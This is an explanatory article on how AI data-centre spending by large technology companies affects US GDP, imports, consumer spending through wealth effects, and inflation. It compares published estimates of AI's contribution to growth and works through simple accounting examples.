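# AI data-centre investment: its effects on growth, prices and tax revenue

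## What is being built and how it enters GDP

An AI data centre is a building full of servers that train and run artificial-intelligence models, together with their power, cooling and networking equipment. A few large technology companies are building them very fast. In early November, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) put the expected 2026 capital expenditure (spending on assets that last more than a year) of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

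Several economists and banks credited this data-centre build-out with most of US growth in 2025. How much a country eventually gains depends first on how much of the spending goes to domestic production, since part of it pays for chips and servers made abroad. It also depends on whether the finished data centres earn a return and whether a government can tax that return. The government able to do so may not be that of the host country.

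### The buildings and the buyers

A conventional data centre runs websites and databases on racks of general-purpose processors. Training or running a large AI model requires an enormous number of simple calculations in parallel, so operators buy specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and wire thousands of them together. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy, explains that these facilities are much more expensive because they pack more electrical power into the same space and need stronger cooling and faster networks. The study is the fullest account of how this spending passes through the US national accounts.

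The AI data-centre industry has three overlapping groups. Hardware vendors design, make and assemble the equipment. Cloud providers own the data centres and rent out computing capacity, often by the GPU-hour. AI labs train the models and sell access to them. Some labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their computing from cloud providers, while Google is both a lab and a cloud provider. The largest data-centre owners are called hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 65% of the world's cloud market. Meta builds on a similar scale but uses its capacity mainly for its own applications.

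The hyperscalers pay up front and hope to recover the money from rents, subscriptions and advertising. For years their older businesses produced more than enough cash for this, but in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta each spent more on capital assets than their operations generated in cash. So did SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes the AI developer xAI. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of these companies are looking to borrow or raise more money to keep building.

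Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks what the four biggest spenders tell investors to expect for the year:

| Company | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

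The October figures add up to $720–740 billion. Microsoft's is slightly lower than in July because other firms delivered capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeds supply. Other totals differ mainly in what they cover. Associated Press' *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026) puts data-centre investment at likely over $700 billion for the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez reaches $828 billion by taking the top of every company's range and including as much as $88 billion from SpaceX.

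None of these totals measures AI investment in the United States, though people often use them that way. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), reports that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the company's gross property and equipment at the end of 2025. Some of the money is spent abroad. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion in its 2025 fiscal year and said only that more than half would be in the United States. The totals also miss some AI investment, because the hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres that others have paid for. Meta, for instance, owns just 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings.

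Economists estimating US investment in AI data centres tend to start from official statistics. The Census Bureau publishes spending on data-centre construction, but the building costs less than the equipment inside it. The closest official category for that equipment is business investment in computers and peripheral equipment, which also includes ordinary office computers. Epoch AI, a research group, isolates AI spending by extending the category's 2015–2022 trend, measured as a share of GDP, and attributing everything above it to AI. The method is reasonable, but Soto and colleagues warn that it may become less reliable over time as other factors shift the trend.

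### Why a $100 server can add $25 to GDP

Gross domestic product is the value of what a country produces within its borders in a given period. One way to measure it is to add up what everyone spends:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is household consumption. I is investment, which covers buildings, equipment, software, research and development, new housing and changes in inventories. G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports.

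Subtracting M removes imports that are already counted in the other terms, though the minus sign is often misread as meaning that imports reduce GDP. When a company buys a machine, statisticians enter the full price under I, wherever the machine was made. If it was made abroad, I includes something the country didn't produce, and subtracting M takes it out. Federal Reserve Education's *Federal Reserve Economic Fundamentals* teaches the subtraction as an accounting correction for this reason. Econofact's *Does an increase in imports directly reduce GDP?* gives a simple example in which a consumer buys an imported laptop for $1,000, so C and M each rise by $1,000 and GDP stays the same.

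Now take a server. An American company pays $100 for it, and $75 of that price covers imported content.

- Investment (I) rises by $100.
- Imports (M) rise by $75.
- GDP rises by $100 − $75 = $25.

If a server costs $100 installed and $75 of that is imported, it adds $25 to American GDP. The $25 is the value added in the United States, perhaps by the firm that did the final assembly, the haulier and the electricians who installed it. The other $75 counts towards the GDP of the countries that produced the imports. If the whole server had come from abroad, it would have added nothing to American GDP. In a similar teaching example from the American Economic Association, a $30,000 car built at home from $15,000 of imported parts adds $15,000 to GDP.

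The $75 is illustrative, but a high import share is realistic. Carpinelli and colleagues find that US imports of computers, peripherals and parts equal more than half of US investment in information-processing equipment. The comparison is rough, because some of those imports are laptops for households. The import share is high because most of the factories are abroad, even though Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea make most AI chips, and other firms build them into servers in Asia and Mexico. In the first nine months of 2025, US server imports came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

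The import value of a server from Mexico includes Nvidia's design work in California and its profit on the chip, both of which are part of American production. In principle, statisticians can add this part back by recording an export of services. If $20 of the $75 were American design income, GDP would rise by $100 + $20 − $75 = $45. Carpinelli and colleagues caution that the statistics may not capture all of this income, in which case the official figures understate US production, though it's hard to say by how much.

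Imports can indirectly reduce GDP if buyers choose a foreign product over a domestic one that they would otherwise have bought. The loss would appear as lower domestic production, and the M in the formula does not measure it.

After the initial purchase, a running data centre produces computing services every year, and these enter GDP separately. A personal ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption. If a lab rents Amazon's servers to train a new model, the rental counts as investment, provided the lab books the cost as research and development. The Defense Department's use of models on Microsoft's cloud counts as government spending, and a foreign firm's use of a Google data centre in the United States counts as an export.

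When a carmaker rents the same servers to run its production line, the rental adds nothing directly to GDP, because the price of the cars already covers the computing and counting both would count it twice. Nobody seems to have data on how the industry's output divides between final buyers and firms like the carmaker. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share currently goes to final buyers, reasoning that other industries have only begun to adopt AI.

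### Growth contributions and annual rates

Claims about AI's contribution to growth are usually in percentage points. If GDP grew by 2% and a category of spending contributed 0.5 percentage points, that category accounted for a quarter of the growth. A category's contribution is roughly its share of GDP in the previous period multiplied by its growth rate.

Suppose a country had a GDP of $10,000 last year, of which $100 was AI investment with $75 of imported content. This year the investment doubles to $200 and the imports double to $150. The extra $100 of investment is 1% of last year's GDP, so the gross contribution, before subtracting imports, is 1 percentage point. The net contribution, after subtracting the extra $75 of imports, is 0.25 points. The choice between the two can greatly change how much growth is attributed to AI investment, and newspapers don't always make clear which one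 they are using.

Growth also depends on the change in spending rather than its level. If the same country invests $200 again next year, AI investment contributes nothing to growth that year, even though companies are still spending twice as much as they used to. Spending would have to keep rising to add a full point every year.

US quarterly growth figures can also mislead because they are stated at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a whole year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, gives an example from late 2003. Real GDP (GDP adjusted for inflation) rose from $10,493.1 billion to $10,597.1 billion in one quarter, a ratio of 1.0099. Raising that ratio to the fourth power gives 1.0402, so the published growth rate was 4.0%, although the economy had grown by only about 1% that quarter.

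Annualising quarterly growth does no harm for a steady series but produces startling numbers for a volatile one. Carpinelli and colleagues report that investment in computers and peripherals grew at an annual rate of 104% in the first quarter of 2025. Within the quarter, it actually rose by a little under 20%.

The agency also converts most quarterly dollar totals to annual rates, multiplying them by four before publishing them. Companies don't do this in their accounts. The four big spenders' capital expenditure of just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 covers three months, and it would appear as more than $840 billion in a table of annual rates.

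### What remains after depreciation and foreign profits

Gross domestic product does not subtract the wear and ageing of equipment, while net domestic product does. The gap between the two changes slowly when a country's capital is mostly roads and houses, but it can change faster when more of the capital is servers, which don't last as long. Alphabet told investors in October that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres with lives of seven to 40 years.

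Suppose the $100 server, once installed, generates $30 of value added a year and is worthless after five years. (These numbers are again invented.) GDP is $30 higher each year, but the server loses $20 of its value each year, so net domestic product is only $10 higher. After five years the owner must buy another server, and another $75 goes abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues expect a similar pattern for the industry as a whole, with data centres having large effects on gross income but, over a long enough period, much smaller effects on net income, because the owners have to reinvest so often.

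The last step, from net domestic product to national income, depends on who the owner is. Domestic product, gross or net, counts production inside the borders, whatever the companies' nationality, while national income counts what residents receive. Statisticians therefore add what residents earn abroad and subtract what foreigners earn in the country. Suppose that $3 of the server's $10 goes to local wages and $7 is profit, on which the host government collects about $1 in tax.

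| Yearly addition in the host country | Domestic owner | Foreign owner |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $30 | $30 |
| Net domestic product | $10 | $10 |
| National income | $10 | $4 |

If the owner is foreign, the host country keeps the wages and the tax. The remaining $6 counts as income of the owner's home country, even if the company leaves the cash in the host country. A country that hosts foreign-owned data centres can report $30 of extra GDP while its residents are only $4 better off.

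The United States mostly benefits from this, since it has roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity and American companies own much of the rest. How much profit reaches the country is less certain. Carpinelli and colleagues could not establish how the location of the data centres relates to the profits that the companies' American subsidiaries report. Those profits depend partly on transfer prices, which are the prices that one part of a multinational charges another.

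## How much US growth comes from AI investment

Estimates of how much US growth has come from AI investment range from roughly none to nearly all of it. The economists making them mostly start from the same official accounts but disagree about which spending counts as AI and whether to subtract imports.

The most quoted figure comes from Jason Furman of Harvard, who calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. His figure does not subtract imports. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, did subtract them and put the contribution of AI investment in 2025 at "basically zero".

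Two teams estimated how much AI investment contributed to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Rubinton and Patro (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, counted hardware, software, research and development, and data centres. According to *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026), they found a contribution of 0.97 percentage points before subtracting imports, compared with 0.81 points for information technology in 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports and estimated that AI investment accounted for about 20% of growth.

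Knightley (2026), of the bank ING, estimates in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that AI investment accounts for about a third of US growth in 2026, after subtracting imports. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, gets 65%, but acknowledges in *The Daily Spark* (Slok, 2026) that he does not subtract imports. Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board calculate a figure for each quarter, and Axios reports two of them in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*.

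| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Imports | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Not subtracted | 92% of growth |
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | Hardware, software, R&D, data centres | Not subtracted | 0.97 points, or just under 40% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Subtracted | About 20% |
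| Hatzius | 2025 | AI investment | Subtracted | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Computers, software, data centres, power facilities | Partly subtracted | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | As above | Partly subtracted | 0.73 points, or 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Subtracted | 36%, taken as "a third" |
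| Slok | First three quarters of 2026 | AI investment, mainly software and computers | Not subtracted | 1.3 points, or 65% |

Slok's 1.3 points are part of the economy's total growth of roughly 2% over three quarters. The other figures in points are at annual rates, so the comparable figure for Slok would be about 1.7 points.

The percentages are also unstable, because growth is a small number and BEA keeps revising it. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2025) put annualised growth at −0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. By November 2026, BEA had revised those figures to 0.1% and 4%, an average of just over 2%. If the contribution of equipment and software had stayed the same, Furman's 92% would now be about 72%.

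Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that consumer spending contributed 0.4 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 1.7 in the second. By Furman's method, that is about 66% of growth in the half-year. This share and the 92% add up to 158% because other parts of GDP pulled growth down.

Even the 20% share may be too high. Carpinelli and colleagues report net contributions of almost 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points for the three quarters, when growth was −0.6%, 3.8% and 4.3%. Together, these rounded figures imply a share nearer 15%. It is generally safer to give the contribution in percentage points than as a share of growth.

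### The Federal Reserve Board's calculation

Soto and colleagues add up four kinds of investment: software, data-centre buildings, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment. For each they multiply its share of GDP by its growth during the quarter, and then by four to put the result at an annual rate. A category that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 5% in a quarter therefore contributes 2% × 5% × 4 = 0.4 points. (The full formula has a further term for compounding, which for a category of this size is usually far too small to notice.)

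Soto and colleagues then do the same for net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. The trade figures don't separate servers from household laptops, so they multiply the imports by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60%, a drag of 0.75 points from imports would become 0.45. They scale exports in the same way.

For the first quarter of 2026 the result was:

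- Gross contribution: 1.18 points
- Net imports: −0.45 points
- Net contribution: 1.18 − 0.45 = 0.73 points

BEA's growth estimate at the time was 2.1%, so the net contribution was about 35% of growth and the gross contribution about 56%. BEA has since raised that estimate to 2.5%, which would lower both shares if nothing else changed.

The previous quarter looked very different. In the fourth quarter of 2025 the same four categories added 0.75 points, but net imports took away 0.61, leaving 0.14. Imports removed about four-fifths of the gain in that quarter and less than two-fifths in the next. The gross contribution rose by a little over half between the two quarters while the net contribution grew fivefold. (As a share of growth, 0.14 points was 28% when BEA thought the economy had grown by 0.5%. It is 70% now that the estimate is 0.2%.)

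A single quarter's net figure depends heavily on the trade data, which are uncertain. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 by half a percentage point, mainly because BEA had revised imports down.

The Board's import correction is also incomplete. Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed estimates that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Only about half of these were computer hardware. The rest included electrical equipment and cooling systems, and some of these must end up in data centres and power facilities. Soto and colleagues count those facilities as investment without subtracting the imported parts. They also treat servers like the average import in their scaling, although companies buy nearly all servers as capital goods. Both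 choices probably make their estimate of the net contribution too high.

Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes the blog Econbrowser, makes a larger correction for imports and gets a much lower estimate. He compares investment in information equipment and software with the full value of computer and semiconductor imports. In August, Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) described the two as "a wash" except in the second quarter. This method overcorrects, since some imported chips end up in cars and appliances. But leaving chips out, as the Board does, ignores the foreign chips inside servers that American firms assemble.

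### The third quarter of 2026

BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at an annual rate of 3.4%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6%, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026).

Imports surged at the same time. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* that trade subtracted 3.3 points from growth and consumer spending added 2.5. Investment and government spending together must then have added about 4.2 points. A good part of that came from inventories rather than new equipment, and BEA lists both as main reasons for the rise in investment.

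On 25 November, the BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter US growth to 4.3%, mostly because investment and consumer spending had been stronger than it first thought (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the stronger investment to the AI build-out and software.

Most of the extra 0.9 points can't simply be attributed to AI, because BEA had also revised AI-related imports upwards. With the new data, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI investment added about as much to growth as AI imports subtracted. By this measure, the economy had one of its best quarters in years with almost no direct net contribution from AI investment.

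Imported AI equipment is subtracted from GDP as an import but also added as investment or inventories. Some commentators have nonetheless described AI as a drag on growth. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, cites analysts at the firm Eyler who calculate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth in the third quarter. That figure may well be right, but it covers only the subtraction, so it doesn't show that AI slowed growth.

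Forecasters expect growth to slow at the end of the year. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of fourth-quarter growth, which was 2.9% on 25 November.

### Why the estimates differ

Software gets less attention in the debate than it should. US companies invest about three times as much in software as in computers, though much of that has little to do with AI. In the second quarter of 2025, software added 3.3 points to the growth of private fixed investment and computers added 2.2, so leaving software out would remove more than half of their combined contribution. Economists who correct for imports subtract mainly hardware, so software's contribution is largely unaffected. Knightley assumes that AI explains most of the recent increase in software spending but concedes that the resulting estimate is probably somewhat too high.

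The choice of equipment category has a smaller effect. Furman's "information-processing equipment" includes medical instruments and photocopiers. Knightley finds that, before imports are subtracted, this broad category together with software and data centres accounts for 50.2% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while computers and software alone account for 44%. Subtracting net imports lowers the narrower measure to 36%. Data-centre buildings contribute little to growth. Companies were spending around $41 billion a year on data-centre construction in mid-2025, and the increase over the previous year was about 0.1% of GDP, according to Advisor Perspectives' *AI led investments driving US economic growth* (2025).

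Companies bought computers and software long before ChatGPT, so some of the growth in this spending would probably have happened anyway. Such spending is roughly 4% of GDP. If it normally grew by 6% a year, it would add 0.24 percentage points to GDP growth. If it grew by 20% instead, it would add 0.8 points, which is 0.56 more than usual. Most of the estimates in the table would attribute the whole 0.8 points to AI or technology. Epoch AI instead counts only the excess over the earlier trend. Soto and colleagues cite work by Brandsaas and four co-authors at the Federal Reserve as another example of this approach. The excess is closer to what people mean by an AI boom, but nobody can observe how spending would have grown without one.

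Prices have become a problem only recently. Growth figures are meant to measure quantities, so a company that pays 13% more for the same server has not invested any more in real terms. Computer prices fell for decades, but Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Knightley uses a producer price index for electronic components to estimate real imports. The choice of index can greatly change the result. If a country's bill for imported servers rises from $100 to $130 and prices have risen by 20%, it has bought about 8% more servers. If prices have risen by only 10%, it has bought about 18% more, so imports subtract more than twice as much from growth. Errors are especially likely when economists use one index for investment and another for imports, because the same server can then appear to have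 two prices.

Stockpiling distorts the timing of AI's estimated contribution to growth. In early 2025 companies rushed to import equipment before new tariffs took effect. Imports of computers and peripherals rose at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter, more than twice the rate for investment in them. The equipment not yet counted as investment was presumably in warehouses or on its way to data centres. Statisticians record such equipment as inventories, which are part of GDP, but estimates of AI's contribution leave inventories out. They subtract the import straight away and count the investment only when a company takes delivery, so the net contribution comes out too low in the first quarter and too high later. In the second and third quarters of 2025, investment in computers grew faster than imports of them, which fits this pattern.

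Something similar may have happened in the third quarter of 2026. Kommersant links part of the surge in imports to a 15% tariff, due to start on 4 December, on polysilicon products, including solar cells that can help power data centres. Since BEA also reports a large rise in inventories, the apparent contribution of about zero in that quarter is probably too low. The problem affects averages over a year or more much less.

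Part of the price of imported servers is income from American design work, and this also pushes the net estimates down. These estimates subtract imported goods without adding back exported design services, so they would leave out this income even if the official accounts recorded all of it. If a quarter of the Board's 0.45-point import drag in early 2026 was American design income, the net contribution was about 0.84 points rather than 0.73. The quarter is a guess, and nobody seems to have a good figure.

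Carpinelli and colleagues also used a method that needs no import correction, adding together the value added in computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. These industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the half-year. The method covers cloud services and chip design as well as new equipment, but it also includes a lot of ordinary IT work, so the 40% is best read as the technology sector's share of growth.

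Whether to subtract imports is the only one of these choices with a clear right answer. They should be subtracted because GDP counts only domestic production, which rules out the 92% and 65% estimates as measures of what AI investment added to American output. The remaining estimates range from about zero to somewhat over a third of growth. The lower end seems defensible for 2025, and the upper end for early 2026.

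### What happens when spending stops rising

Suppose that companies spend $600 billion in one year and $700 billion in each of the next two, in an economy with a GDP of about $30 trillion, and that half of the spending goes on imports.

| Year | AI investment | Change | Gross contribution | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 billion | | | |
| 2 | $700 billion | +$100 billion | +0.33 points | +0.17 points |
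| 3 | $700 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The builders and electricians keep their jobs in the third year, even though the spending adds nothing to growth. If spending went back to $600 billion in a fourth year, it would subtract 0.33 percentage points from growth, or 0.17 points after accounting for lower imports. Imports reduce how much the boom adds to growth, and they would also reduce how much a bust subtracts.

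In August, *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reported that analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to rise from 1.4% of US GDP in 2025 to roughly 3% in 2027 and then stay there until 2029. Some of that money goes abroad or into things other than AI. The rise to 3% would add around 0.8 percentage points a year to GDP growth, before subtracting imports. Once spending grows only as fast as GDP, it adds very little to growth. If GDP grows by 2%, for example, spending worth 3% of GDP contributes 0.06 points. Any larger contribution after 2027 would have to come from what the data centres produce.

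### What growth would have been without AI

None of these figures shows how much lower growth would have been without the AI boom. Platypus Economics' *The economy grew mostly AI did it* attributes more than three-fifths of growth over five quarters to AI-related spending, but warns that this is an accounting result, not a clean comparison with a world without AI.

The gross figures are the furthest from a comparison of growth with and without AI investment. If a company cancels a $100 server with $75 of imported content, American production falls by $25 at first. The eventual loss depends on the state of the economy. It is less than $25 if the electrician who would have installed the server finds work on a factory or a block of flats instead. Without the build-out, some of the money might have gone into housing or other investment, and the Federal Reserve might have set lower interest rates.

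In a weak economy, the electrician might stay unemployed and spend less in local shops, which would make the loss more than $25. Economists call this knock-on effect a multiplier. Chinn suspects that the multiplier is small for imported equipment, because few American firms could have made a substitute, and that it is perhaps small for much of the capital spending too. The exception is the construction of data centres and power stations, because that work takes place in the United States.

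Bivens, in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, rejects the claim, made by many commentators in 2025, that only AI had kept the US out of recession. Growth averaged 2.4% a year between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, and slowed only to 2.2% over the following year. Bivens agrees that AI spending was strong, but a net contribution of a few tenths of a point is hardly enough to make the difference between 2.2% growth and a recession. The claim is more plausible if AI also supports consumer spending.

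### Spending from stock-market gains

Consumers still spend very little on AI directly. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month. AI's indirect effect on consumer spending could be much larger, because hopes for AI have pushed up share prices and people tend to spend more when they feel richer (the wealth effect).

Knightley estimates it as follows:

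- Since ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, households' financial assets have risen from $109 trillion to $142 trillion, a gain of $33 trillion.
- Households spend an extra 1.5 cents for each extra dollar of wealth, which makes about $500 billion.
- Spread over 14 quarters, that is about $36 billion a quarter, or $144 billion at an annual rate.
- This equals 0.65% of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2026, and 0.44% of GDP.

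The calculation attributes the whole $33 trillion gain to AI. But people also save from their wages, inflation raises asset values, and share prices would presumably have risen somewhat without AI. If AI caused half of the gain, the effect would be half as large.

The 1.5 cents is Knightley's own assumption. It is based on a 2025 Federal Reserve paper by Beach, Gamber and Moran, in which the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth and the other four-fifths spend about 7.5 cents. The average was 2.6 cents up to 2020, and Knightley reasons that it has fallen because wealth has become more concentrated. But the top fifth hold 72% of the country's wealth, and if they received 72% of the gains, the average would be 2.7 cents. They would have to receive about 90% for the average to be 1.5 cents. That is possible in a share-price boom, though Knightley doesn't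 show it. Other forecasters use higher numbers. Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) uses four cents per dollar of stock wealth, and Northern Trust's *The world depends on wealth effects* uses five.

Economists usually treat these propensities as a yearly flow, so a household that becomes $100 richer and stays richer spends an extra $1.50 every year. Knightley instead treats the 1.5 cents per dollar as a total that households spend once, over three and a half years. Taken literally, that would mean an extra $36 billion of spending in every quarter of that period. Consumer spending would be higher than without the boom, but the boom would add nothing to its growth after the first quarter.

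If the same 1.5 cents is a yearly flow, then by mid-2026 households were spending about $500 billion a year more than they would have without the gains, or 1.5% of GDP. That extra spending grew by roughly $140 billion a year over three and a half years, so it added a little over 0.4 points to annual growth. Knightley's 0.44 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the contribution to growth, but only on this reading, which Knightley did not use. The effect on the level of spending, at 1.5% of GDP, is more than three times as large.

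On the yearly reading, the choice of propensity makes a big difference:

| Extra spending per dollar of wealth, per year | Extra yearly spending by mid-2026 | Addition to annual GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cents (Knightley) | $0.5 trillion | 0.4 points |
| 2.6 cents (Beach, Gamber and Moran) | $0.9 trillion | 0.75 points |
| 4 cents (Oxford Economics) | $1.3 trillion | 1.2 points |

All three rows are still based on the full $33 trillion being due to AI, with no adjustment for the part of the extra spending that goes on imported goods.

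In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, Bigot and Espic (2026) describe a statistical model they built for the Banque de France. It explains quarterly consumption by income, government transfers, credit, unemployment and share prices. In the model, consumption also tends to return to a long-run relationship with income and wealth, which has separate terms for the richest fifth and everyone else. They fitted the model to data from 1990 to 2019, applied it to later years, and concluded that rising wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1% growth in consumption in 2025. Consumption is nearly 70% of GDP, so this amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth.

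This is higher than Knightley's figure, but it covers all gains in household wealth, whatever their cause, and a single year rather than an average over three and a half years. The model also assumes that each income group still responds to wealth as it did before the pandemic. Share prices also tend to rise when people expect good times, and that expectation might lead them to spend more anyway. Goldman Sachs found a far smaller effect. investingLive's *Wealth effects flip from drag to boost for US consumption* (2025) reports that the bank's analysts thought changes in wealth had taken 0.2 percentage points off annualised consumption growth in the second quarter of 2025 and added 0.3 points in the third.

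Some wealth effect seems likely. Baker points out that the total wage bill rose by only 0.6% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, too little to support consumption growth of 3.8%. If AI caused half of the effect that Bigot and Espic estimate, it added about 0.35 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025 through the stock market. That is about the same as technology investment's average net contribution in the first three quarters of that year. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* treats the stock-market channel as more important than investment and puts their combined effect at over a percentage point.

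Like investment, wealth adds to growth only while it rises. Chinn used Bigot and Espic's results to estimate what would happen if households' real wealth stayed flat in 2026, after rising by 5% in 2025. Consumption growth would fall by about one percentage point and GDP growth by about two-thirds of a point. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to keep real wealth flat for the year.

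## How the build-out affects inflation and interest rates

US inflation has been above the 2% target set by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, for more than five years. In 2026 the AI data-centre build-out became an additional cause, and in September the Fed raised interest rates for the first time in three years.

The build-out pushes prices up by using scarce chips, by competing for construction workers and materials, and by making shareholders wealthier and more willing to spend. It also raises some electricity bills. The heavy borrowing that pays for it mainly affects interest rates.

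### Chips and consumer electronics

AI servers need memory chips, as do phones, laptops and games consoles. Chip factories take years to build, so when data centres buy more memory there is less for everyone else and the price rises. ABC News' *Massive AI buildout poses inflation threat as consumers pay more for electricity* (2026) cites an estimate by JPMorgan Chase that some memory chips will cost as much as 400% more at the end of 2026 than in 2024.

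Manufacturers have passed some of this on. In June Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15–25%, and one MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999. Microsoft announced on the same day that the Xbox would cost $100 more. Sony, Dell and HP have also raised prices.

The 13.1% annual rate at which computer prices rose in the third quarter works out at about 3.1% within the quarter.

Consumer price indices cover only what households buy, so when Microsoft pays more for a server, the effect on consumer prices is indirect. They rise if the shortage that raised server prices also raises laptop prices, or if companies recover their costs by charging more for subscriptions and other products.

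Higher electronics prices add more to inflation when electronics make up a larger share of household spending. In a hypothetical case where electronics were 2% of spending and their prices rose by 15%, they would add 0.3 percentage points to inflation (2% × 15%). According to ABC News, many economists expected in July that AI investment would add roughly half a percentage point to core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy, by the end of the year.

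### Construction workers, shareholders and lenders

Evidence on construction costs comes mostly from what businesses tell Fed officials. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee July 28–29, 2026* (2026), a record of the meeting at which officials set interest rates, mention large price increases for steel as well as chips. Several officials also described strong demand for electricians, machinists and engineers in AI-related work, with "notable increases in their wages", but gave no figures.

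Demand for data-centre workers has not visibly raised average pay growth. Hourly earnings rose by 3.5% in the year to June, down from 3.9% a year earlier, and the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee September 15–16, 2026* (2026) put the rise in the year to August at 3.1%. The trades involved probably account for too small a share of total wages to move the average. If they received 2% of all wages and their pay rose by 10% instead of 3%, average pay growth would increase by only 0.14 percentage points. Pringle (2026), in *Unless you’re helping build a data center or have a side hustle*, reports that pay was still lagging behind prices in October except for people with the skills data centres need.

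Rising share prices also add to demand in the wider economy. Randy Kroszner, a former Fed governor, says in Marketplace's *The AI boom created an inflation problem. What's the Fed to do?* (2026) that people made wealthy by AI may be more likely to buy houses and spend. On Knightley's low estimate of how much of their gains people spend, rising share prices had raised yearly spending by about 1.5% of GDP by mid-2026.

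No price index isolates this effect. It is most likely to appear in services, because they depend heavily on local labour and are hard to import. The July minutes record faster inflation in core services other than housing over the previous year. Many other things could explain that, and nobody seems to have estimated AI's share.

A hyperscaler that sells bonds competes with the government and other companies for investors' money, so investors can ask for a higher interest rate. Between the Fed's July and September meetings, yields on Treasury bonds (US government debt) with maturities of two to ten years rose by around 0.35 percentage points. According to the September minutes, market commentary attributed the rise to several factors: heavy borrowing for AI, geopolitical tensions, strong economic data, uncertainty about the Treasury's programme for buying back its own bonds, and the expectation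 that the Fed would raise rates. It is unclear how much of the rise came from AI debt.

### When higher prices become general inflation

A shortage of memory chips makes laptops more expensive relative to haircuts. Economists call this a relative price change, and it needn't cause lasting inflation. If electronics prices jump by 15% in one year and then stay there, they add 0.3 percentage points to inflation that year and nothing the next. Households that pay more for a laptop also have less to spend on other things, which holds other prices down a little.

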